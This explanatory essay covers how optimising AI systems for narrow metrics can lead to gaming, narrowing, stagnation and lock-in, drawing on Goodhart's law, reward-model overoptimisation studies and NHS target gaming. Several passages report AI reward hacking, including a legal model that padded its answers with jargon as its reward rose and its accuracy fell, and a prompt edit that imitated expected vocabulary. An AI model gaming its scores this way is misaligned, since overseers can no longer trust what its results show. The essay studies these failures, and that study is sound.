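# Optimising AI systems for narrow metrics and the risk of entrenched stagnation

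## What a narrow metric is, and what stagnation and lock-in would mean

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) adjust a system until some number improves, compare the result with other versions by a second number, and watch a third once customers have the product. Each of these is a metric, a number used to judge a system, a person or an organisation. Optimisation means pushing a metric as far as it will go, and virtually every AI algorithm works that way, according to *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a blog post from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies the industry. This approach has produced very capable systems, but it has also raised the worry that years of optimising hard for a few metrics reduce variety, discourage people from looking for better methods, and leave poor choices in place after everybody knows they are poor.

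Most of these metrics are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for a goal that is hard to measure. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives a reason why a proxy rarely matches its goal: whoever runs a competition has to produce the score in time and on a budget. A journal would like to know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, but it can't, so a university that hires by publication record can't know either.

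A narrow metric captures only part of what its users care about, often the part for which data was already available. The h-index is one example. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. According to *Building less-flawed metrics*, this measure was chosen largely because a citation database already held the data.

### Where an AI system meets a metric

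A language model meets its first metric in pretraining, the long opening phase in which it learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average penalty for the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(actual token | the text before it)

where N is the number of tokens. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69; if it gave one in a hundred, 4.6. An algorithm shifts the model's internal weights in whatever direction lowers the average, and does so an enormous number of times. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out that in deep learning the measure is the target by definition.

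Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model writes whole answers, and something scores them, such as a program that runs the code or a second model that has learned what people prefer. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. It reinforces tricks as much as skills if they score equally well, which is part of why the economist Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, blames this stage for "distorted" intelligence.

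Someone has to decide which version of a system to keep, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Some people defend benchmarks, including the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, says that a benchmark's score must keep tracking the ability the test is meant to measure. Training on the test items or reporting only the flattering results weakens that link.

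Choosing between models by benchmark score is a form of optimisation, even though it changes no weights, and it can go wrong without anyone cheating. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses one such case (an LLM is a large language model). In each round, an automated loop proposes several new versions, scores them on a fresh set of test items, and installs the best one if it beats the current version. Suppose every proposal is actually half a point worse than the current version, but noise in the test scores leads the loop to install one anyway in, say, one round in five. Real performance then falls by a tenth of a point per round on average, or five points over fifty rounds, while the loop records every replacement as a gain. The problem gets worse with more proposals per round, but using more test items reduces it.

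The last stage at which a metric shapes an AI system is deployment, when a company manages the system by a performance indicator. Partnership on AI reconstructs how Facebook changed its News Feed around the start of 2018. The goal was to improve users' well-being, and Facebook used "meaningful social interactions" as a stand-in. It asked a panel of thousands of users which interactions they had found meaningful, built a model to predict such interactions, and added the prediction to the code that ranks posts. The number the software maximises is therefore three steps removed from well-being. The company estimated that related changes to its video product cut time on Facebook by about 5% in one quarter, so the new metric did have an effect, but Facebook published no evaluation of its effect on well-being.

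### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern claimed

People who worry about metrics usually cite Goodhart's law, usually in words Charles Goodhart didn't write. In 1970 Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped estimate an equation that linked the amount of money in the British economy to incomes and interest rates. The link looked stable. If the equation held, the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone, and it used this as one argument for dropping its direct limits on lending in 1971. Banks then competed so fiercely for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it again, and the broad money supply grew far more than the equation predicted. Goodhart recalls in the memoir *Whither Now?* that the equation broke down "within a couple of years of being estimated". The equation for a narrower definition of money,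 which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, kept working. Goodhart saw the same pattern in most developed countries, where the worst breakdown was nearly always in the definition the central bank had picked.

Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, states that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart's law*, an entry he wrote decades later for an encyclopedia of central banking, describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.

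In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about how to evaluate social programmes, argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell counted these as two laws, and people tend to forget the second. One of his examples concerns police forces under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solve. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more old burglaries, some of which he probably hadn't committed. This corrupted both the crime statistics and the sentencing. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

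The famous sentence "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities. Strathern was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had written nearly the same thing a year earlier. In the paper's example, the more everyone expects an upper-second-class degree, the less useful that degree is for distinguishing between students. This can happen without any cheating, even if all the students have improved.

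Goodhart's claim is about a relationship between two quantities, Campbell's is about corruption of the number and of the work behind it, and Strathern's is about a measure that no longer discriminates between the things it measures. Goodhart's formulation never used the word "gaming", as Hood and Piotrowska observe in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, though many people take gaming to be the whole of his law. Gaming also hardly fits his case, because the banks of 1972 wanted market share and had no interest in the money supply as a statistic. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark that wider readings may have left the term ambiguous, and that Campbell arguably made the point first.

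The popular version of Goodhart's law is false if read literally. A thermostat targets the temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure, as the blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* points out. The number of smallpox cases likewise remained a good guide to whether the campaign against smallpox was working. Goodhart's own wording has a counterexample too. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes the economics writer Noah Smith, who notes that governments promoted hand-washing because it was associated with less disease, and it still is. In these cases, what is measured either is the goal or directly causes it. The money supply was neither. Its link to incomes depended on the habits of banks, which the new policy changed. Goodhart didn't object to targets as such, and advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting, according to *trying to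 do something you probably shouldn't*.

### Four outcomes that can come apart

Optimising for a metric can go wrong in four ways, which writers on the subject tend to confuse. Gaming means raising the score without advancing the goal. Hood and Piotrowska retell an old Soviet cartoon in which a factory meets its tonnage target by making a single gigantic nail. The nail is real and no rule forbids it, but nobody can use it. Narrowing means that the range of methods, answers or topics in use shrinks. Stagnation means that progress towards the goal stops or slows markedly, whatever happens to the score. Lock-in means that a choice persists because it is hard to abandon, even when people know of a better one or could find one.

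Gaming, narrowing, stagnation and lock-in can each happen without the others. Suppose a phone company answers its customers with a chatbot and judges it by the share of enquiries it closes. Gaming occurs if the bot closes some chats without answering, even if its real answers improve every month, the engineers are trying a dozen designs, and the company can cancel on thirty days' notice. Narrowing occurs if the engineers drop every design but one, even if that design keeps getting better, the bot closes only the enquiries it has answered, and the company can still cancel. Stagnation occurs if the answers get no better for two years because the remaining enquiries are hard, even if the engineers keep working on all twelve designs, nobody cheats, and the company can leave whenever it likes. Lock-in occurs if the company knows a rival's bot is better but keeps its own because switching would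 mean a year of reworking the billing system, even if the old bot is still improving through several designs and without gaming.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines lock-in differently, as a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and stays dominant, and it takes falling diversity as the measurable sign. This is a reasonable choice for beliefs, but it makes narrowing and lock-in hard to tell apart, because diversity also falls when a population's views converge one year and scatter again the next.

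Stagnation is probably the hardest of the four to establish, because a score can rise without any progress toward the goal, and may level off only because the task is nearly complete. Even *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024), a philosophical paper that sets out criteria for stagnation in science, concedes that talk of stagnation across whole disciplines remains "highly speculative".

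### Two methods and a funding rule

Stagnation can occur even when a metric measures exactly what a laboratory wants. For example, a laboratory might have money for only one method at a time and fund whichever scores higher that month. Method A starts at 60 and gains 4 points for each month of funding, up to a ceiling of 80. Method B starts at 40 and gains 6 points for each month of funding, up to 95. A method's score doesn't change without funding.

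The laboratory picks A, which scores 60 against B's 40. A month later A scores 64 and B still scores 40, so it picks A again. After five months A reaches 80 and stops improving, B is still at 40, and the laboratory goes on paying for A indefinitely. If it had chosen B from the start, B would have reached 76 after six months and 82 after seven, which is more than A can ever reach, and 95 in the tenth month. The laboratory is at a local optimum, a position that no small change improves although a better one exists further away. A one-month trial of B wouldn't reveal the mistake, because B would still score only 46.

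This rule is sensible over a single year. The monthly scores for the first twelve months add up to 920 for A and 915 for B, and B's total takes the lead only in the thirteenth month, so a manager who faces an annual review does well to leave B alone. A real laboratory also wouldn't know about the 95. It would see a method 20 points behind with a somewhat better growth rate, and many methods like that never succeed.

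### The worry as a chain of four claims

The full worry is that the score diverges from the goal, optimising the score reduces the variety of methods, success with the remaining methods discourages the search for others, and the result becomes hard to leave. The two-method laboratory got stuck even though its score matched the goal perfectly, so the later claims can hold without the first. Each claim can be wrong on its own, and different evidence would count against each.

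If people pushed a metric hard and an independent check on the goal kept rising in step, that would be evidence against the claim that the score diverges from the goal. For a model, that check might be held-out data, meaning test items kept out of training and selection. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between score and goal, or how often the two disagree by a very large amount. A goal that levels off while the score climbs would therefore count against the strong version but not the weak one.

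Yong, Groome and Tan (2026) make the most sweeping version of the claim about variety in *The sterile society*. They argue that competition on a proxy eliminates whatever is inefficient at raising it, including things the system will need when conditions change. The paper is theoretical, with illustrations from pop music, football and city streets, and contains no measurements of its own. Evidence against the claim would be that the number of methods or answers in use did not fall after heavy optimisation, or that only the bad methods disappeared. Existing counts are mixed. Qiu and colleagues found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of concepts in people's messages to chatbots after new GPT models came out, but also some increases over time. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues in which AI raised individual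 scientists' output while their collective work clustered around established topics. If the finding holds up, it is an example of variety narrowing without anyone gaming a metric.

If success discourages search, the organisations with the best scores should spend less on untried methods than their rivals do. Evidence that they spend as much or more would count strongly against the claim. Automated search offers a small-scale version of the problem. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve use a language model to write algorithms, test them, and give the best ones back to the model as examples. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) reports that, in experiments with a small model, this kind of search stopped improving and did worse than prompting the model without examples. The proposed explanation is that when a problem needs specialised knowledge, earlier winners lead the model away from the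 best answer. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it.

If people easily abandon an established metric or method soon after something better appears, that is evidence against lock-in. Persistence alone is weak evidence for it, because people also keep things that are still the best available. An incumbent can also survive when switching would be easy. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* describes a possible case in which a model version is selected partly by luck and the developers then reuse the same test items, so every challenger has to beat the lucky score. Switching would take no effort, but nobody can see that they should. Some established metrics do lose their place. Facebook changed its ranking even though users then spent less time on the site, and central banks have largely abandoned the monetary targets that prompted Goodhart's law and now target inflation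 itself.

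## How a score parts from the goal it stands for

A score can diverge from its goal in several ways, and a fix for one may not help with another. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four routes

The regressional route is usually the mildest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but ability depends on more than height, so the tallest recruit will usually be a less exceptional player than his height suggests. Drafting this way doesn't change the relationship between height and ability, so a coach who knows how strongly the two are correlated can work out how much to lower his expectations.

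In the extremal case, the relationship between score and goal breaks down at high values. Suppose an insurer estimates storm damage from a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The estimates are fine in ordinary weather but wrong in the worst storms. Years of extra data from ordinary days wouldn't reveal the error, so the extremal case is harder to anticipate than the regressional one.

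The causal route requires somebody to act. For example, a company measures strong wind in a valley and fills the valley with windmills, which slow the wind. The gauge was accurate and the company may have understood the physics, but building the windmills changed the relationship the company was relying on.

The adversarial route requires a second party with aims of its own. The standard story is that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. (Manheim and Garrabrant are careful to call the episode "supposed".)

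Of these examples, only the cobra breeders gamed the score, so a score can fail even when everyone involved is honest. The four routes also overlap. In Goodhart's case, the Bank of England changed its policy, and commercial banks with other aims changed their lending. This could count as causal or adversarial.

### The best of a thousand

The regressional route is simple enough to calculate. Take 1,000 candidates, which could be job applicants or versions of a program. Give each a goal value G from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Give each an independent error E from the same distribution, and let the proxy be their sum:

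M = G + E

The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average. M has a variance of 2, hence a standard deviation of 1.41, so the best proxy score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for how much of such a score is real. With both averages at zero, the expected goal value of a candidate who scores M is

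M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E))

The two variances are equal here, so half the score is real, and the winner is worth about 2.3.

The selected candidate is worth less than its score of 4.6, but selection has still captured most of the available gain, since a candidate picked at random would have been worth 0 and choosing by the goal itself would have yielded only 3.24. Selection also keeps working as the pool grows. The top scorer among a million candidates scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. As long as the errors are normally distributed, the regressional route alone can't make the goal fall, or even stop it rising.

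The proxy becomes less useful for comparing the highest scorers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that when the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero among ever higher scorers. The paper calls this case "benign" when the goal varies more than the error, because the goal then still rises without limit.

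### When one large error wins

How a proxy's errors are distributed matters more than how large they are. A proxy that overstates every candidate by exactly ten points still ranks them perfectly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this point to argue that not every flaw in a proxy must eventually do damage. The damage comes from rare, enormous errors.

If the goal value and the error are both normally distributed, a score of 4.6 could come from a goal value of 2.3 and an error of 2.3, or from an average goal value and an error of 4.6. The bell curve falls off so steeply that the even split is about 200 times likelier, so a high score is good evidence of a good candidate. If the errors instead follow a power law, with a 1 in x³ chance of exceeding any x above 1, about one candidate in a thousand has an error above 10. In a large pool, the top score most likely comes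 from one of these errors, which are as likely for a mediocre candidate as for a good one.

The table gives the average goal value of the top scorer in each case.

| Candidates | Normal errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.04 |

The two proxies are equally good with ten candidates, but with a million, selection on the second proxy has lost nearly everything it gained. The usual checks wouldn't reveal this, because the second proxy's power-law errors have a smaller standard deviation than the first's normal errors (0.87 against 1), and the second proxy correlates better with the goal across the whole pool (0.76 against 0.71).

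El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the goal has an upper limit and the proxy's errors follow a power law, stricter selection first raises the average value of the goal and then returns it to what it would have been with no selection. By their rough rule for safe selection in that setting, a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal justifies keeping no fewer than about the top half of candidates, 0.99 justifies keeping the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires 0.99995. Hardly any real metric comes close to that. If the goal instead has a much thicker tail than the error, the highest scores are excellent guides to the goal, and selection can be as strict as one likes.

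Their proofs mostly assume that error and goal are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption and construct a case in which large errors tend to come with low goal values, as might happen if the tricks that raise a score take time away from real work. Maximising the proxy then pushes the goal to its minimum. In this example, errors with a thinner tail make the goal fall faster, so thin tails are not always safe.

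### Over-optimised reward models

Experiments are needed to show whether the scores used to train AI systems have thin or thick tails. The obvious place to look is the reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment, on models from the GPT-3 generation. Human judgments are expensive, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) served as the "gold standard" in place of people. They used it to compare the answers in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of the results. Then they optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

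They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. If d is its square root, the gold score under best-of-n followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score climbs, peaks at d = α/2β, and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a somewhat different form that also rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more training data made the results better. The curve made a successful prediction, too: the researchers chose it after seeing values of n up to 1,000, and it held up to 60,000.

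If the errors had been normally distributed, the regressional route alone would have left the gold score rising along with the proxy score. So either the errors were distributed differently or another route was at work. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal route and give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data. Length can also mislead by the causal route. Informative answers may just tend to be long, in which case padding an answer raises its score without making it more informative. Gao and colleagues left out the adversarial route because they thought their models too weak to manipulate a proxy, and they warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

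Later work has found over-optimisation well beyond this setting. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and in selection among finished answers. The survey's claim that too much training on a flawed score will eventually make quality drop is too strong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which performance on the goal may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

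Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data. In their model, a developer with M comparisons has seen at most 2M answers, so the best possible outcome is to pick the best of those. The best of N normal draws grows only as the square root of log N. This gives a ceiling on the gain roughly proportional to

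√min(log M, K)

where K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K passes log M there is nothing left to gain from pushing harder, only a risk of fitting the proxy's mistakes. They tested the data half of the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted closely (though for the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well). If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. The judge was again a model rather than people, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new model.

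This work bears on a dispute about whether developers can know when to stop optimising. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that there is plausibly, by default, a point past which further optimisation harms the goal, that nobody can locate this point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation set on principle. The experiments count against the strongest version of this argument, since both teams found regular curves. But they found them by consulting a gold standard thousands of times, and no such standard exists for real users.

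Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with thin-tailed errors. This is mildly reassuring, because they also prove that if the errors were heavy-tailed, a model could earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before training, even under the usual penalty for moving far from the original model. Since heavy tails are common elsewhere, they expect that future sources of reward might have them.

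The penalty can also fail in practice. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose training reward climbed while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. In a smaller held-out sample, accuracy had already dropped from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, when the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, KL divergence reached about 10 with best-of-n and far higher values with reinforcement learning. The figures may not be directly comparable, but a limit on KL divergence would have had to be extremely tight to prevent this drop in accuracy.

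### Systems that keep their own best-scoring edits

The calculation compared its thousand candidates once, on fresh scores. Automated self-improvement repeats the comparison, often on the same few test items. Hu and Tang's *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* studies language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model receives its current instruction and some of its failures, then writes four new versions. The loop then applies the keep-if-better rule, replacing the current instruction with the new version that scores highest on a selection set, but only if that version outscores the current one.

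The winner's score is biased upward because the winner is usually both better than average and lucky. Suppose the true quality of the four versions varies with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and scoring on 16 items adds noise of 5.6 points. The best scorer will lead the average version by about 6.5 points, of which only 1.5 reflect a real difference in quality. With 256 items, the noise drops to 1.4 points, and 2.8 points of a 3.4-point lead are real. This is the regressional route again, and the same ratio of variances gives the real share of the lead.

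Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses before the main experiment, in which small Qwen models sorted questions by type, sorted bank customers' queries and worked on school mathematics problems. The loops reused their selection items throughout, and the researchers checked the results on 600 held-out items. When a loop had only 16 selection items, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the held-out items. With 256, the gap shrank to between 1 and 5 points.

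The loops still often led to improvement. On question sorting, the smallest model gained 13.7 points of real accuracy with 16 items and 24.2 with 256. On bank queries, the reported gain with 16 items was 12.5 points, but real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a negligible change. On mathematics, hardly anything helped, whatever the number of items. Much of the trouble was that most rewrites after the first made things worse, so there were few real improvements for the rule to find.

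Hu and Tang tested three stricter rules for accepting edits: a standard significance test, a threshold calibrated on earlier pilot runs, and a two-stage rule that picks the winner on half of the items and requires it to win again on the other half. The calibrated thresholds improved single decisions on fresh items, but none of the three rules beat keep-if-better over whole runs, because stricter rules also reject good edits. With 16 items, the calibrated threshold ended about 2 points behind keep-if-better and the two-stage rule 1.6 points behind, both within the range of chance, while the significance test missed most of the available gain on question sorting.

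Hu and Tang offer "lock-in" as a possible explanation. This is the effect described earlier, in which every challenger has to beat a lucky score on reused items, and it may make the simple rule stricter by itself as a run goes on. Their results fit this explanation, since the gains from edits that replaced an earlier winner were overstated less than the model for fresh items predicts. But they didn't isolate the cause, and in the one setting where they drew new items every round, the final gain was no better. This lock-in is also weaker than that of a company stuck with its billing system. Scoring the starting and current versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

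Adding test items makes a score less subject to luck, but it doesn't help when a change raises the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case from Wahi (2026) in which an automated edit to a prompt raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit got the model to imitate the expected vocabulary but did not improve its precision at identifying defects.

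### Paying for one of two tasks

Selection leaves candidates as they are, but people change what they do to earn a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed how this affects an employer who can measure only part of a job. Their leading example is a teacher who can spend effort on basic skills, which a test measures, and on curiosity and clear writing, which it doesn't.

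Call the effort on the two tasks t₁ and t₂. The employer gains B(t₁, t₂) from them, and the effort costs the teacher C(t₁, t₂). The employer sees only a test result x, which is t₁ plus random noise with variance σ², and pays a wage of αx + β, where α is the bonus rate and β a fixed salary. The teacher dislikes risk to a degree r. The payoff to the teacher, expressed as an equivalent sum of guaranteed money, is

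αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

The last term is the cost of having one's pay depend on luck. The fixed salary only divides the total between the two sides, so the best contract is the one that maximises B − C − ½rα²σ², given that the teacher will choose whatever effort suits the teacher. If the teacher does some of both tasks, the best bonus rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

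B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₂ describe how effort on one task makes further effort harder on the same task or the other. The important ratio is C₁₂/C₂₂, the amount of unmeasured work the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured work.

Suppose the test is perfectly accurate, so σ² is zero and the denominator is 1. An extra hour on basic skills is worth 10 to the school, an hour on the unmeasured work is worth 8, and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of the unmeasured work. The best bonus is then 10 − 8 × ½ = 6 per hour. If the unmeasured work is worth 20 an hour, the best bonus is zero, even though basic skills are still valuable and the test is perfect. If it is worth more than 20, the formula gives a negative bonus, but that would be pointless if teachers can lower the results at will, so the best bonus stays at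 zero. If work on basic skills makes the other teaching easier, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay a larger bonus than basic skills alone would justify.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who finds an hour on one task no harder than an hour on another. If any bonus is tied to the measured task, this worker spends every hour on it. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, even though delays are common and easy to measure. If the builder's care and attention to detail are essential and impossible to measure, a flat fee is best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

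The flat fee depends on the assumption that people are happy to work up to a point and, within that limit, will divide their time as the employer asks. In most earlier models, workers disliked every minute of work and did nothing without a bonus. Under those conditions a flat fee would buy no work, and a distorting bonus might well be better than none.

George Baker's 1992 paper *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* examines the closely related question of what makes a measure fit to reward. In Baker's model, workers see their situation before deciding how hard to work. Effort raises a good measure most in the situations where effort is most valuable. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the problem as imperfect measures leading people to work hard in the wrong situations.

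Imagine a support desk where half the calls are easy and half are hard, and effort is equally valuable on both. Effort on easy calls raises the number of closed tickets, but effort on hard calls doesn't, because they take days regardless. If the company pays a bonus per closed ticket, staff will work on the easy calls and neglect the hard ones. Closed tickets and profits may still have risen and fallen together for years, because both depend on the number of customers. Staff don't control that number, so the correlation is irrelevant to whether the bonus directs their effort well, though it would impress most managers.

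### How far the comparison with AI training goes

The argument about competing tasks also applies to AI training wherever a scarce resource has to be divided. Maier and colleagues note that a trained model can't fully meet even a perfectly specified objective, because its parameters, data and computing are all finite. If a developer uses more of a fixed training budget on the skills that the reward measures, other skills get less of it, much as the teacher's curiosity lessons did. Baker's question applies too, so a developer should care whether the changes that training can make to a model move the score and the goal together. A high correlation between the two across existing answers doesn't establish this.

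Researchers have to measure case by case how strongly two skills compete. Practice at programming may well improve a model's reasoning in other areas. C₁₂ is then in effect negative, and the formula supports optimising harder for the score.

The comparison fails on motives, because a model doesn't dislike effort and has no wage to worry about. The developer pays for the computing, so the model has no private cost corresponding to C. A noisy reward doesn't require extra pay for risk either. It does harm through the regressional route instead, when training reinforces answers that scored well by luck. The flat fee has no exact counterpart. A builder on a flat fee still works with care, but a model that gets no reward for a skill doesn't practise it. It keeps what it learned in pretraining unless training on something else erodes it.

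## What targets did to hospitals, schools and universities

Public services are a good place to test the multi-task model because governments have often imposed a target in one area but not in a neighbouring one. Under the model, a strong reward for measured work should pull effort away from everything else. This happened in some hospitals and schools. In others, the measured work improved, and researchers who looked for damage elsewhere found little.

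### Waiting for an operation

In 2000 a patient of the National Health Service (NHS) in England could wait 18 months or more for a non-emergency operation. The government told hospitals that nobody should be waiting longer than 18 months by March 2001, then lowered the limit by three months at a time until it reached six months at the end of 2005. It also began rating each NHS organisation from zero to three stars, based on a few key targets and a longer list of other indicators. Managers could lose their jobs over bad results and got more freedom for good ones. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" and compares it to Soviet planning.

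Fear of the consequences of missing targets seems to have mattered. From 1996, English ambulance services were expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. Once the target counted towards their star ratings, in 2002–03, even the worst service reported nearly 70%. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared hospital waits in England and Wales, where the main difference after 2001 was what happened to hospitals that failed. Waits fell in England relative to Wales.

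However, frightened managers had reason to falsify reported waits. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) therefore used hospital discharge records, which neither England nor Scotland used to police its targets, alongside the official waiting lists. Scotland had followed the same health policies as England until 1999 and then declined to adopt the English regime. Propper and colleagues subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England after 2000, a method called difference-in-differences, so that anything affecting both countries equally would cancel out. Relative to Scotland, the share of waiting patients in England who had waited over six months fell by about 20%, the share over nine months by 35%, and the share over a year by 60%.

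*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), a second paper by the same team, looked for the damage that the multi-task model predicts. The average wait fell by 13 days. The wait at the 90th percentile, which only one patient in ten exceeds, fell by 55 days, while the shortest waits grew by about a day. English hospitals could have kept their lists short by adding fewer people to them, but they added 8% more and admitted 11% more. They treated as many emergencies as before and kept patients in hospital for just as long.

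If anything, death rates improved, which counts against the idea that the target did great harm. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland (from an average of 1.7%), and the rate among heart attack patients fell by 2.1 points (from an average of 15.8%). It's hard to see how shorter queues for hip replacements would save people with heart attacks, so English hospitals were probably improving for other reasons too, which makes the comparison with Scotland less reliable. Propper and colleagues therefore ran a second test within England and found that the hospitals closest to breaching their limit admitted the most extra patients.

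### How hospitals gamed the targets

Gaming was still common. A spike in responses at eight minutes suggested to inspectors that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. Services also defined life-threatening emergencies very differently. Some put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%. A target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours led many local NHS bodies to refuse bookings more than 48 hours ahead.

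In the worst case that Bevan and Hood describe, a major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The hospital could do this without falsifying any numbers. This is the teacher's problem from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, with much worse consequences. Hospitals' star ratings were also a poor guide for patients to what no target covered. One study of adult intensive care found no relationship between a hospital's stars and its clinical quality.

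In the investigations that Bevan and Hood collected, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. Nobody audited the data systematically, so Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the reported improvement was real.

Discharge records mostly settle that question for operations. A hospital could pause a patient's recorded wait by suspending them from the waiting list, but discharge records count all the time between the decision to operate and the admission, and they also show that waits fell. They omit patients whom hospitals removed from the list entirely. When the share of patients about to breach the limit rose by one percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 extra patients a quarter, suspended 8 more and removed 14 more. Propper and colleagues could not follow the removed patients, some of whom may have died, recovered or gone elsewhere, while others may never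 have got their operation.

Waiting-list figures could also be misleading under Scotland's gentler regime. Scottish hospitals gave an exception code to some patients, such as those who had missed an appointment or had a low-priority condition, and the official statistics left these patients out. In December 2002 they made up 28% of everyone waiting. Propper and colleagues point out that Scotland officially met its 12-month target but would have missed it under English counting rules.

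### Four hours in the emergency department

Another English target, which came fully into force in 2004, required emergency departments to treat and discharge, transfer or admit 98% of patients within four hours. The share of patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, according to figures that Bevan and Hood cite from the national auditor. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had, up from 69% two years earlier. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Under a related target for finding emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

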